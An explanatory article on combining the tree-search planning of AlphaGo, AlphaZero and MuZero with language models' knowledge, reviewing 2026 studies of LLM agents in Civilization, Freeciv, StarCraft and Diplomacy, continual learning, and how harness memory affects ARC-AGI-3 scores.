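# Combining the long-horizon strategy of game agents with the broad knowledge of large language models

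## What game agents and language models each do well

Game-playing agents and large language models have very different strengths. A game-playing agent chooses its moves by planning, which means comparing the likely results of different actions. The best-known examples are AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, all from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), which play Go and a few other games better than any person. A large language model predicts text. It has learned from so much human writing that it can produce a usable answer on almost any subject, but the first and largest part of its training gives it no goal to pursue. Several research groups have tried to build systems that combine planning with broad knowledge.

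Combining game agents with language models is most attractive for long-horizon tasks, such as running a company or a research project, in which actions bring benefits only after hundreds or thousands of further steps. Go is at the short end of this range. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls a move AlphaGo made in 2016 that commentators first thought was a mistake but that proved useful about a hundred moves later.

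Programs for board games have had the same two parts since the 1950s. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes them as a search function, which simulates looking ahead, and an evaluation function, which scores each position. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still used it when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programs of that generation were designed to try every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. This worked badly in Go, where the first real progress came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some lines of play and deliberately leaves others out.

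### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150 possible sequences of moves, a number with 360 digits. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrows this search with two neural networks. The first is a policy, which gives the probability that the agent will take each available action, so the search can focus on a handful of plausible moves. The second is a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given position. In Go, this estimate amounts to the chance of winning. If it is good, the search can stop after some moves instead of playing every line to the end.

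DeepMind trained the networks in stages. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen before, it was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier programs. DeepMind then trained a copy of this network with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is adjusted toward those that earn more reward. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, which is called self-play, and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

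A value network trained on complete human games memorised their outcomes and did poorly on new games, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team avoided this by generating 30 million training positions, each from a different game of self-play.

During a match, AlphaGo combines the two networks in a tree search, which examines many possible sequences of future moves. It runs many simulations, each starting from the current position and choosing moves by a fixed rule until it reaches a new position. There the policy network assigns probabilities to the available moves, and AlphaGo evaluates the position. The 2016 version does this by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast playout to the end of the game. AlphaGo then adds one to the visit count of each move along the path and updates that move's average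 with the new evaluation. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

In October 2015 the program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

### The search rule

At each position in the tree, the search goes to the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

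Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after making the move. P is the prior, the probability that the policy gave the move before any search. N is the total number of visits so far to all moves from this position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets how heavily exploration is weighted relative to the results so far. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues state the rule in this form for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

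The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is large when a move has a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits. Early in a search, the choice of move therefore depends mostly on the policy, and later it depends mostly on the averages.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits, so √N is 10. Move A has a good average, a high prior and 80 visits. Move B has a slightly worse average and only 3 visits. The last row of the table shows the same move B with a lower prior.

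| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| B, with a lower prior | 0.45 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

If the policy gives B a prior of 0.05, B has the higher score and the search tries it next, even though its results so far are worse than A's. If the prior is 0.01, the search does not try B next, although B is just as strong a move in both cases.

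A low prior mainly delays a move rather than ruling it out. If the averages in the example stay the same and every further visit goes to A, the weaker version of B catches up when N reaches about 570. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, so it would visit B again, though fairly late. With a prior of 0.001, it would not visit B again within those 800 simulations.

The prior thus determines what the search explores, and the formula works with a prior from any source, including a language model. A model trained on a lot of text about a game, business or chemistry can identify actions worth considering before anyone has tried them.

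Such a prior need not come from a strong player. Silver, Huang and their co-authors found that a policy trained only to imitate people worked better inside AlphaGo's search than the one improved by reinforcement learning, even though the improved policy easily beat it when the two played without search. They guessed that this was because people pick a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. For the value function, the self-play version did better. This is one finding from one game, but it suggests that knowing which options people tend to consider can be useful even when their skill is not.

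The fourth game against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo lost, shows how a prior can mislead. A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that the program had given Lee's move 78 a probability of one in ten thousand. A search that follows the rule above barely explores such a move. This may not be why AlphaGo lost, and the same researcher thought it was hard to tell which weakness was responsible. AlphaGo Zero has some protection against such blind spots in its training games because a quarter of the prior at the starting position of each search is random noise, so every move has some chance of being tried.

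### Learning without human games, and without the rules

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights (the numbers that set how strongly each connection in a network acts) and no human games. It has one network for both jobs, which returns a list of move probabilities p and a value v. In every position of a self-play game this network guides a search of 1,600 simulations. The share of visits that each move receives, written π, is usually a much better policy than p, because it has look-ahead behind it. The end of the game supplies the result z. Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity smaller:

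(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first part pulls the value toward the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities toward those the search produced. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets to learn from. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for three days and 4.9 million games, after which AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. With a larger network and 40 days of training, it reached a rating of 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The same network without search was rated 3,055, so even a very good policy gained more than 2,000 points from search.

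AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report that AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but it compensated by focusing on more promising ones. Although the method is general, the team trained a separate network for each game, so each trained player can play only one.

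AlphaZero also depends on being given the exact rules. It uses them to work out the position after each simulated move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. Few tasks outside games come with such exact rules. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaces the rules with a world model, which predicts what will happen next from the present state and an action. One function turns recent observations into an internal state. Another takes a state and a simulated action and returns the next state and the immediate reward. A third gives the policy and value for any state, as in AlphaZero. The internal states only have to lead to correct predictions of reward, value and policy, which the search uses, so they don't need to resemble a board.

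The search rule is almost the same as before. The constant c now rises slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits, and the program rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1 because video game scores have no natural limit. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for the average score across 57 Atari video games. Search helped less in the video games, where the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

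Such a search looks less far ahead than it may seem. In training, MuZero predicted only five steps ahead. Anything further off has to come from the value function, which in the Atari games discounted each further step by 0.3 per cent, so a reward a thousand steps away counted for about a twentieth of its size. The foresight of these agents is largely a compressed record of how millions of earlier games turned out. A task that takes a year and happens only once leaves no such record, which is a second reason for wanting knowledge from elsewhere.

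### How a language model comes by its knowledge

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of building the model, developers give it a very large body of text and other data and have it predict each token from the ones before it. The loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the total loss.

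Pretraining a language model is close to the first stage of training AlphaGo's policy network, with human sentences in place of human Go moves, but predicting text draws on much more knowledge. Some grasp of chemistry, law or chess helps to predict the next word in a chemistry paper, a court ruling or a chess commentary, and a large enough network learns a good deal of each. It acquires a prior over nearly everything people write about. But pretraining scores the model only on how well it predicts the text, not on what happens after a move, as self-play does.

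After pretraining, developers adjust the weights further, in part by reinforcement learning, and then release the model. When someone asks it a question, the model bases its answer on its context, which includes the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software around it selects one and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. A few worked examples in the context can change the answers a great deal without changing the weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts as long as the examples stay in the context.

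In a March 2026 paper, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik compare learning from observation, which includes a language model's text prediction, with learning from action, which includes reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, they say that learning from observation scales well and finds useful patterns, but is cut off from action and can't tell correlation from causation. Learning from action stays tied to real consequences and can discover new solutions, but needs enormous amounts of trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on 4.9 million games.

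This contrast describes where each kind of system starts. It has become less sharp, and it is no longer true that language models cannot plan at all. Next-token prediction does not itself compare alternative courses of action as a tree search does, but a model can write out alternatives in its context and weigh them there, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing this well. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that language models now solve more ambitious problems over increasingly long periods, most visibly in programming.

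### Fixed weights and forgetting

AlphaZero learns during training, and its weights stay fixed while it plays, though people often suppose that it learns from its opponent during a match. The 2017 paper describes a network that is "updated continually", but the phrase refers to the training run, which ended before the matches against Stockfish. The search tree does grow during a game. After each move it plays, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree below that move and discards the rest. The program can't learn from a loss until its developers train it again. After the match in Seoul, the AlphaGo team expected to spend weeks going through the games to see how to improve the program.

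Language models are in the same position. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, gives the example of a user who praises a model for a good answer during a chat. The praise does not change the model's weights. Such a model is frozen, meaning that it can adapt only through its context or through notes stored outside the model. Combining it with a frozen planner produces a system that is also frozen.

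The missing ability is continual learning, which means acquiring new skills during use, after the main training, without losing old ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the problem as training a model on a sequence of tasks without letting its performance on earlier tasks fall. Performance usually does fall, often steeply, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so changing them for a new task disrupts what it learned from earlier ones.

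Researchers first described this forgetting in small networks in 1989, and it persists in large ones. *CLaaS* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones. In *TFGN*'s experiments (2026), a model that had just trained on Chinese text put Chinese characters into its answers to English prompts, and after training on JavaScript it put bits of code into its mathematics. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new, but Han, Song and Park (2026) note in *A Deafening Silence* that the old data are often unavailable. They traced much of the forgetting to the output weights for tokens that seldom occur in the new text. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable.

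Self-play largely avoids catastrophic forgetting. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. One likely reason is that the task never changed. Another is that each round of training drew on the last 500,000 games, which is a form of experience replay. Neither condition holds for an assistant that learns tax law and then a new programming language.

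People disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regard it as a major obstacle to general AI, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said continual learning may be easier than it seems. It might also be unnecessary. People often say that a new employee becomes useful after about six months, and a model whose context could hold six months of work might never need to change its weights. *TFGN* argues against relying on long contexts in this way, and observes that the leading laboratories keep their models current by training them further, on about a trillion tokens at a time. Released models still have frozen weights by default, but Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes experimental research at the Massachusetts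 Institute of Technology in which models wrote their own training notes and updated their weights from them.

### Where a language model can enter

The parts of AlphaZero and MuZero suggest several roles for a language model in a joint system. It can propose actions, supplying the prior P in the search rule. It can judge positions, supplying the values that the search averages into Q. It can predict outcomes, as MuZero's learned model does, in situations with no written rules. Outside the search, it can set the tasks that an agent practises and the rewards for them. Or it can be the whole agent, choosing actions directly from the situation with no separate planner. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes one such agent, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which runs on the language model Gemini and plays video games through an ordinary keyboard and mouse.

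Mistakes do different amounts of harm in these roles. A poor prior wastes time, but enough further search can make up for it. A biased judge is harder to correct, because averaging a thousand estimates with the same bias does not reduce the bias. AlphaZero avoids this problem only because its games end and the rules determine the winner. A faulty predictor leads the search to plan for events that will not happen. An error in the reward is worse still, because a better planner will only pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

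Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, is the most prominent advocate of combining game agents' planning with language models' knowledge. In March 2026, on the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, he wrote that Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and the use of specialised AI tools will together "prove to be critical for AGI", or artificial general intelligence. One such tool, he suggested, is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a general model could call on. This is a forecast about his own company's technologies, and he supports it mainly with successes in mathematics and science, where wrong answers tend to be easy to detect. David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers, takes the opposing view that AI needs to move beyond human data. He and his co-authors had already warned in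 the AlphaGo Zero paper that such data may "impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it.

Go gives some support to both learning from people and learning from self-play. The first AlphaGo combined human knowledge with search, and the policy trained on human games guided that search better than the one refined through self-play. AlphaGo Zero then became stronger without using human games. In the fairest comparison, the team trained the same network design on expert games instead of self-play. That network predicted professional moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught player had exact rules, an undisputed winner at the end of each game and an unlimited supply of games. How much of its advantage would remain in tasks without these conditions is an open question.

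## Civilization: language models in a long strategy game

AlphaGo Zero practised on millions of games in which both players saw the whole board. Civilization, a series of commercial strategy games, is closer to the tasks for which broad knowledge would help most. A player runs a civilisation for several hundred turns, choosing what to research, where to build cities, and which rivals to fight or befriend. The map hides much of what rivals do, and a decision may take many turns to show its effect. Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can draw on written advice about the game, because its training data probably includes many of the guides players have written over the past decade. Having read those guides doesn't ensure that it can act on them for 300 turns in a row.

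### The CivBench experiment

In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had language models play full games of Civilization VI against the game's built-in opponents. The models receive text instead of pictures and act through 76 tools, which are commands they can call. Some tools give orders, such as moving a unit or changing what a city produces. Another 27 report on the state of the game. An ordinary program, not a second language model, writes these reports, so the same query in the same position always returns the same text.

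In one example, the agent requested an overview on turn 87, which showed that it ranked second to Babylon. It then listed its units, identified a barbarian warrior three tiles from an undefended settler, and ordered its horse archers to shoot. Before ending the turn, it wrote in a diary that it would kill the warrior on the next turn and found a city the turn after. A full game takes thousands of tool calls and two to eight hours, and costs between $31 and $229 in fees.

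The agent sees only what it queries, whereas a human player notices the minimap, the scores and the health of the units without trying to. If the agent never asks how close its rivals are to winning, it doesn't find out. This matters because Civilization VI has six kinds of victory, and a rival can win through science or religion without attacking. This design let Andrews and colleagues distinguish an agent that had no access to some information from one that could have had it but didn't ask.

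Every model received the same playbook of more than 200 lines, which the team had refined over ten games. The playbook warned that agents would get only the information they queried, and advised them to check diplomacy, the spread of religions and all players' progress toward victory every 20 turns. It also required a diary entry each turn, including concrete plans for the next five to ten turns.

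The team ran all 23 games in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. These models are now at least six months old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several stronger ones since.

### What the agents failed to do

The agents won 3 of the 23 games, all by science in the easier of the two scenarios. They won none in the other scenario, which allows only a military victory, but the team played it only four times.

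| Model | Games | Wins | Follow-through on plans within 10 turns | Defeats with no check of victory progress in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 48.2% | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 63.2% | 4 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 65.8% | 1 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | not measured | 0 of 1 |

Ignorance of the game does not explain these results well. The playbook recommended four or five cities by turn 100, and the agents other than Kimi averaged between 4 and 4.67. Andrews and colleagues instead examined two habits and measured each separately.

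The Proactive Monitoring Rate shows how much of its activity an agent spends on the wider situation:

monitoring rate = calls that check the strategic situation / all calls except housekeeping, such as ending the turn

It came to between 0.96 and 2.13 per cent, depending on the model. The agents checked progress toward victory every 30 to 75 turns, although the playbook said every 20, and they did not check more often as the end approached. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the winning rival at least 20 turns before the end. In 8 of them, the agent made no check during those last 20 turns. In the other 12, it checked and still lost, so better monitoring alone would probably not have changed the result of many of these games, and the team does not claim that it would have.

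For the second habit, the researchers took plans from the diaries and looked at what the agent did over the next ten turns. They call the measure RAG@10, short for Reflection–Action Gap, although a higher value means better follow-through:

RAG@10 = (plans carried out + half of the plans partly carried out) / all plans

The score is the percentage of an agent's written plans that it carried out, with a partly completed plan counting as half. The models scored between 48.2 and 65.8 per cent. The plans not carried out at all within ten turns included "Found second city" and "Check victory progress". Some of these were carried out later, but extending the limit to twenty turns raised the combined score only from 57.7 to 63.4 per cent, and 27.5 per cent of the plans had still not been carried out at all.

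A low score can also come from good play. An agent that planned a new city and then found an army on the site should change its plan, but RAG@10 counts this as a failure. The scores are based on only 142 plans from 13 games. A smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted and graded the plans, and one of the researchers agreed with 92 per cent of its grades in a sample of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 had the worst follow-through but the most wins, which is a reason not to treat RAG@10 as a measure of skill. With so few games, the wins are also weak evidence of which model is better.

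The playbook also makes the results harder to interpret. Earlier versions gave firm rules, such as spending gold once it passed 500, but the team softened these into advice to give the agents more freedom. An agent that checks every 40 turns may be treating that advice as optional. Andrews and colleagues describe the lapses as departures from instructions rather than a lack of ability. They also didn't compare the agents with a simple scripted player using the same tools, so nobody knows what monitoring rate would be normal. Even so, the agents could have got the information with one simple call, and in 8 of the 20 defeats they didn't make that call when it mattered most.

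### Mistaking the score for the position

An agent with all the relevant facts must still judge which position is better in the long run. AlphaZero uses a value function for this. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, tested this judgment in language models using Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization. They saved positions, had the game's built-in players play each one to the end several times, and averaged the final scores. They then asked language models which of two positions would turn out better.

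In about a quarter of the pairs, which Liu and colleagues call scoreboard traps, the position with the higher current score had the worse future. One side may have invested in something that pays off later, while the other has a lead that will not last. Five leading models chose correctly on only 26 to 34 per cent of these traps, where guessing would give 50, but on 77 to 82 per cent of the remaining pairs. The models evidently rely on the visible score. If these pairs are typical, always picking the higher score would be right about 74 per cent of the time overall, and the language models would be right about two-thirds of the time.

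Traps are most common early in a Freeciv game, making up 55 per cent of pairs in the first tenth and 8 per cent in the last. The models' judgement is therefore least reliable when decisions have the most time to take effect. A tree search that used such a model to evaluate early positions would favour quick gains.

### Separating strategy from execution

One response to these failures is to give the model less to do. Andrews and colleagues cite Vox Deorum, a 2025 hybrid system for another version of Civilization, in which a language model decides on strategy and other software carries it out. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between several copies of one frozen language model. A central planner writes a separate plan for each area of the game, and six specialist controllers turn the plans into moves. The controllers handle technology, government, diplomacy, cities,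 civilian units and military units.

The separation protects slow investments from emergencies. When a model plans everything in a single answer, an approaching army tends to dominate the plan, and the granaries and marketplaces that would have strengthened the cities never get built. In SAGA, an attack changes the military plan but not the research target. Every six turns, another copy of the model reviews progress and sets new goals with deadlines, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns. This review happens immediately if enemy troops appear near a city.

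SAGA also handles information differently from CivBench. On every turn, the planner automatically receives a short summary of each area's state, progress toward current goals and any threats. It can then use tools to look up details. An ordinary program also translates map coordinates into sentences about which enemy is near which city and in what direction, because language models are unreliable at working this out from numbers.

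Jin and colleagues compared SAGA with five other language-model agents in Freeciv, playing ten 150-turn games with each. All six agents used the same model, Doubao-Seed-1.8. SAGA had the highest average score, 60.7 against 47.8 for the runner-up, but scores varied so much between games that this difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that SAGA had more buildings, the kind of slow investment it was designed to protect. It averaged 16.3 buildings, and no other agent averaged more than 7.5.

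Removing the look-up tools forced the planner to work from a dense description of the state and halved the score to 30.9. Removing the regular goals lowered the score to 45.1 and the number of technologies from 13.4 to 5.9, but did not reduce military strength. The agent still reacted to threats, but it abandoned research halfway and switched production before buildings were finished. This resembles the dropped plans in CivBench and suggests that an agent follows through better when something outside the model keeps restating its goals.

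### Lessons carried from game to game

A frozen model that starts each game with an empty context will repeat its old mistakes, even those it recognised at the time. In addition to its memory of the current game, SAGA therefore stores a written analysis of every finished game. A copy of the model reviews the game's record, picks out the decisive events and links each to the decisions that led to it. One analysis traced a military collapse on turn 107 to a lag in technology. Before a new game, the model condenses the last four analyses into a strategy document, which the system consults each time it sets goals.

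Over five successive games on the same map, SAGA's score rose from 57 to 90. Jin and colleagues gave the same memory to the other agents, and two of them gained more, one rising from 31 to 81 and another from 35 to 80. Both finished far above SAGA's first-game score, so in this test five games of written lessons made more difference than having a better architecture. However, the other agents' scores varied sharply from game to game, so their final scores are only rough.

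Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with SAGA on four maps, and in each case the fifth game was better than the first. They conclude that the lessons transfer to different maps. But each series of five games appears to have stayed on one map. If so, the results show that the method works on several maps, but not that lessons from one map help on another. After four games on the same map, the agent may just have learned where the good land is. Playing the fifth game on a new map would test whether the lessons transfer.

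The model writes these analyses after the game has ended, so it can't mistake a temporary lead for a winning one, as a judgement made during play can. Identifying the decision that caused the result is still guesswork. The model's explanation is plausible, but nobody tests it by replaying turn 60 with a different choice. Liu and colleagues' system for saving and replaying Freeciv positions could be used for this test.

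### Stored episodes and stored skills

Other systems store something closer to specific actions than a lesson such as "invest in technology earlier", which leaves the agent to work out the details. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) describes EpicStar, an agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Its memory holds 4,592 moments from five games that a scripted player won, each with the time, the situation and the action taken. At every step, EpicStar finds the three most similar moments from the same point in the game and copies the action from the closest. It uses the language model only at intervals, to fill gaps in the copied actions. With GPT-4 Turbo, EpicStar won 75 per cent of its games at the fifth difficulty level, against 60 per cent for an earlier agent that relied on summaries of the current game. When both agents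 used the same models, EpicStar used about a seventh as many tokens.

Much of this strength comes from the scripted player. When Wu and Hu switched off the language model's own suggestions in a version based on GPT-4o mini, the agent still won 60 per cent of its games at that level, compared with 67.5 per cent for the full version. Removing the suggestions made more difference at the next level, where the win rate fell from 30 to 17.5 per cent. The approach also depends on new situations resembling old ones. In Jin and colleagues' Freeciv tests, their version of EpicStar was the only agent that got worse over five games, dropping from 23 to 17. They attribute this to the retrieval, which failed to find relevant memories among so many possible states.

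A skill is more general than a recorded moment. The idea of a skill library for language-model agents goes back to Voyager, a 2023 agent for the building game Minecraft. Voyager writes its skills as program code and stores them, so it can call them again when a later task needs them. In *ASH*, Schneider, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out as a limitation that Voyager and similar agents read information from the game's internal state that a player looking at the screen would not have.

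*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents COS-PLAY, a system that stores skills as structured text. Each entry states the skill's purpose, when to use it, the steps, when to stop, and what should have changed afterwards. In the board game Diplomacy, a scouting skill applies at the start of the game or when the agent has lost track of its neighbours. The skill succeeds once the agent has worked out the intentions of at least three neighbours, and the agent abandons it if someone attacks its home territory. The agent looks for a new skill when the current one is finished or isn't working, or when the agent's short note about its current aim changes sharply.

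After each game, a second agent cuts the record into segments and compares them with the skills in the bank. If a segment matches a known skill, it counts as further evidence about what that skill does. The scouting skill had 28 such segments, and the bank kept only the effects that occurred consistently. Recurring behaviour that matches no known skill becomes a new one. The agent also merges near-duplicates and removes unused skills. In Diplomacy, it discovered 121 skills over the course of training but kept only about 55 to 70 active at a time.

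COS-PLAY runs on Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is small by current standards. It beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 25.1 per cent on four single-player games (2048, Tetris, Candy Crush and Super Mario Bros.), with gains of 11 to 41 per cent on individual games. COS-PLAY had practised these games and GPT-5.4 had not, so the comparison shows that practice can make up for a large difference in size on a narrow task. None of the four games requires planning on the scale of Civilization. COS-PLAY did much worse than GPT-5.4 in the two multiplayer games. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, it won 39 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-5.4.

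The skill bank was only partly responsible for the improvement, because Wu and colleagues also trained the model's weights, first on games played by GPT-5.4 and then by reinforcement learning. A model trained only on GPT-5.4's games averaged 409.5 points across the four single-player games, and adding the finished skill bank lowered its average to 359.5. Reinforcement learning without a skill bank averaged 359.9, while the full system averaged 924.4. The skills helped only the model that had developed alongside them. Such a skill bank may therefore be hard to transfer to another model, although a stronger model might make better use of it than an 8-billion-parameter one.

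### Whether stored text counts as learning

Only SAGA's written notes change from one game to the next. Whether this is continual learning depends on the definition. SAGA became more capable during use, going from 57 points to 90, but it does not meet the stricter definition in *Beyond Static Models*, which requires training the model.

Adding notes to written memory cannot cause catastrophic forgetting, and deleting them restores the original model. Developers can also read and correct the notes, which matters for both safety and performance. But SAGA can still forget lessons because it builds its strategy document from only the last four games. A lesson from the first game is gone by the sixth unless the agent relearns it from a later game.

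The more serious doubt is whether a model will act on a lesson it has read. CivBench's agents had a playbook of lessons from earlier games throughout, but they checked their rivals' progress far less often than it advised. Scoreboard traps give a cleaner comparison. After Liu and colleagues warned the leading models that visible scores can mislead, the models still got only 32 to 38 per cent of the traps right. A much smaller model whose weights the team had trained on the outcomes of replayed games got 77.5 per cent right. The warning was only one line, and a page of worked examples might have helped more. But people who judge positions well usually can't write down everything they know, and there is little reason to expect a language model to do so in its notes.

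SAGA's results are compatible with this. Its lessons are mostly about what to do and when, such as changing the form of government early, and the model could already carry out such instructions. Notes seem to work well for facts or decisions that fit into a sentence, but less well for judgement that takes many examples to acquire. Some agents therefore combine stored memories with further training. ASH, which plays Pokémon and Zelda games, keeps images of key moments as a long-term memory and retrains its weights on internet videos whenever it gets stuck.

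### ARC-AGI-3 and memory within a game

Progress on another set of games has been much faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135. At the release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 per cent, which a revision in April raised to 0.50. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which played nearly all of the CivBench games, all scored below 1 per cent.

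The scoring is strict. It compares the number of actions a model needs for each level with the number needed by the second-best of ten people who were new to the game:

level score = (human actions / model actions)², with a maximum of 1

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the points, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A model that forgets what it has tried and repeats it will lose points quickly, even if it eventually solves the level.

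By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, and these two differ mainly in what the model can remember from one action to the next. The standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses it when the record grows too long, a process called compaction.

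| Model | What carries over between actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at release (April revision) | official test conditions | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official test conditions | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | earlier reasoning, with compaction (OpenAI's own test) | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | official test conditions | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | notes chosen by the model | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | earlier reasoning, with compaction | 99.9% |

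OpenAI had already drawn attention to the effect of memory in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, and that the model scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI preserved it. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first under official conditions. The size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two figures may come from different conditions.

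Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mattered more than increasing its reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The test cost about $19,000 with the adapter, instead of $26,000. On games it solved in both setups, Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it did not have to repeat its earlier reasoning.

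The gap probably arises because a model that relies on notes must decide what will be important before it knows. A player who discovers that a red tile opens a door will write that down, but may leave out three failed attempts that would have explained the next level. Preserved reasoning still contains those attempts. This can't be the whole explanation, since the adapter changes two things at once and outsiders can't inspect the reasoning it preserves. Squaring the score also makes the gap look larger. A model that solved every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline would score about 63 per cent, and a model that solved some levels perfectly and failed the rest could get the same score.

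Memory also doesn't account for most of the progress since March. With the standard harness alone, OpenAI's models improved from 7.8 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 62.7 per cent (GPT-6 Astra). ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. In effect, this was a world model like MuZero's, except that Astra wrote it in text during the game, without separate training for it.

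Some of the progress may come from familiarity with the type of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On a private set of similar puzzles, the model improved far less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. GPT-6 Astra came out later still, so the same doubt applies to it.

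It also matters whether a harness is general or made for one task. At the release of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts OpenAI's settings because they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. SAGA is closer to the hand-built kind. Its instructions contain expert advice on strategy, and its tools and threat alerts are specific to the game, so its results are weak evidence of how the same model would perform in a different game.

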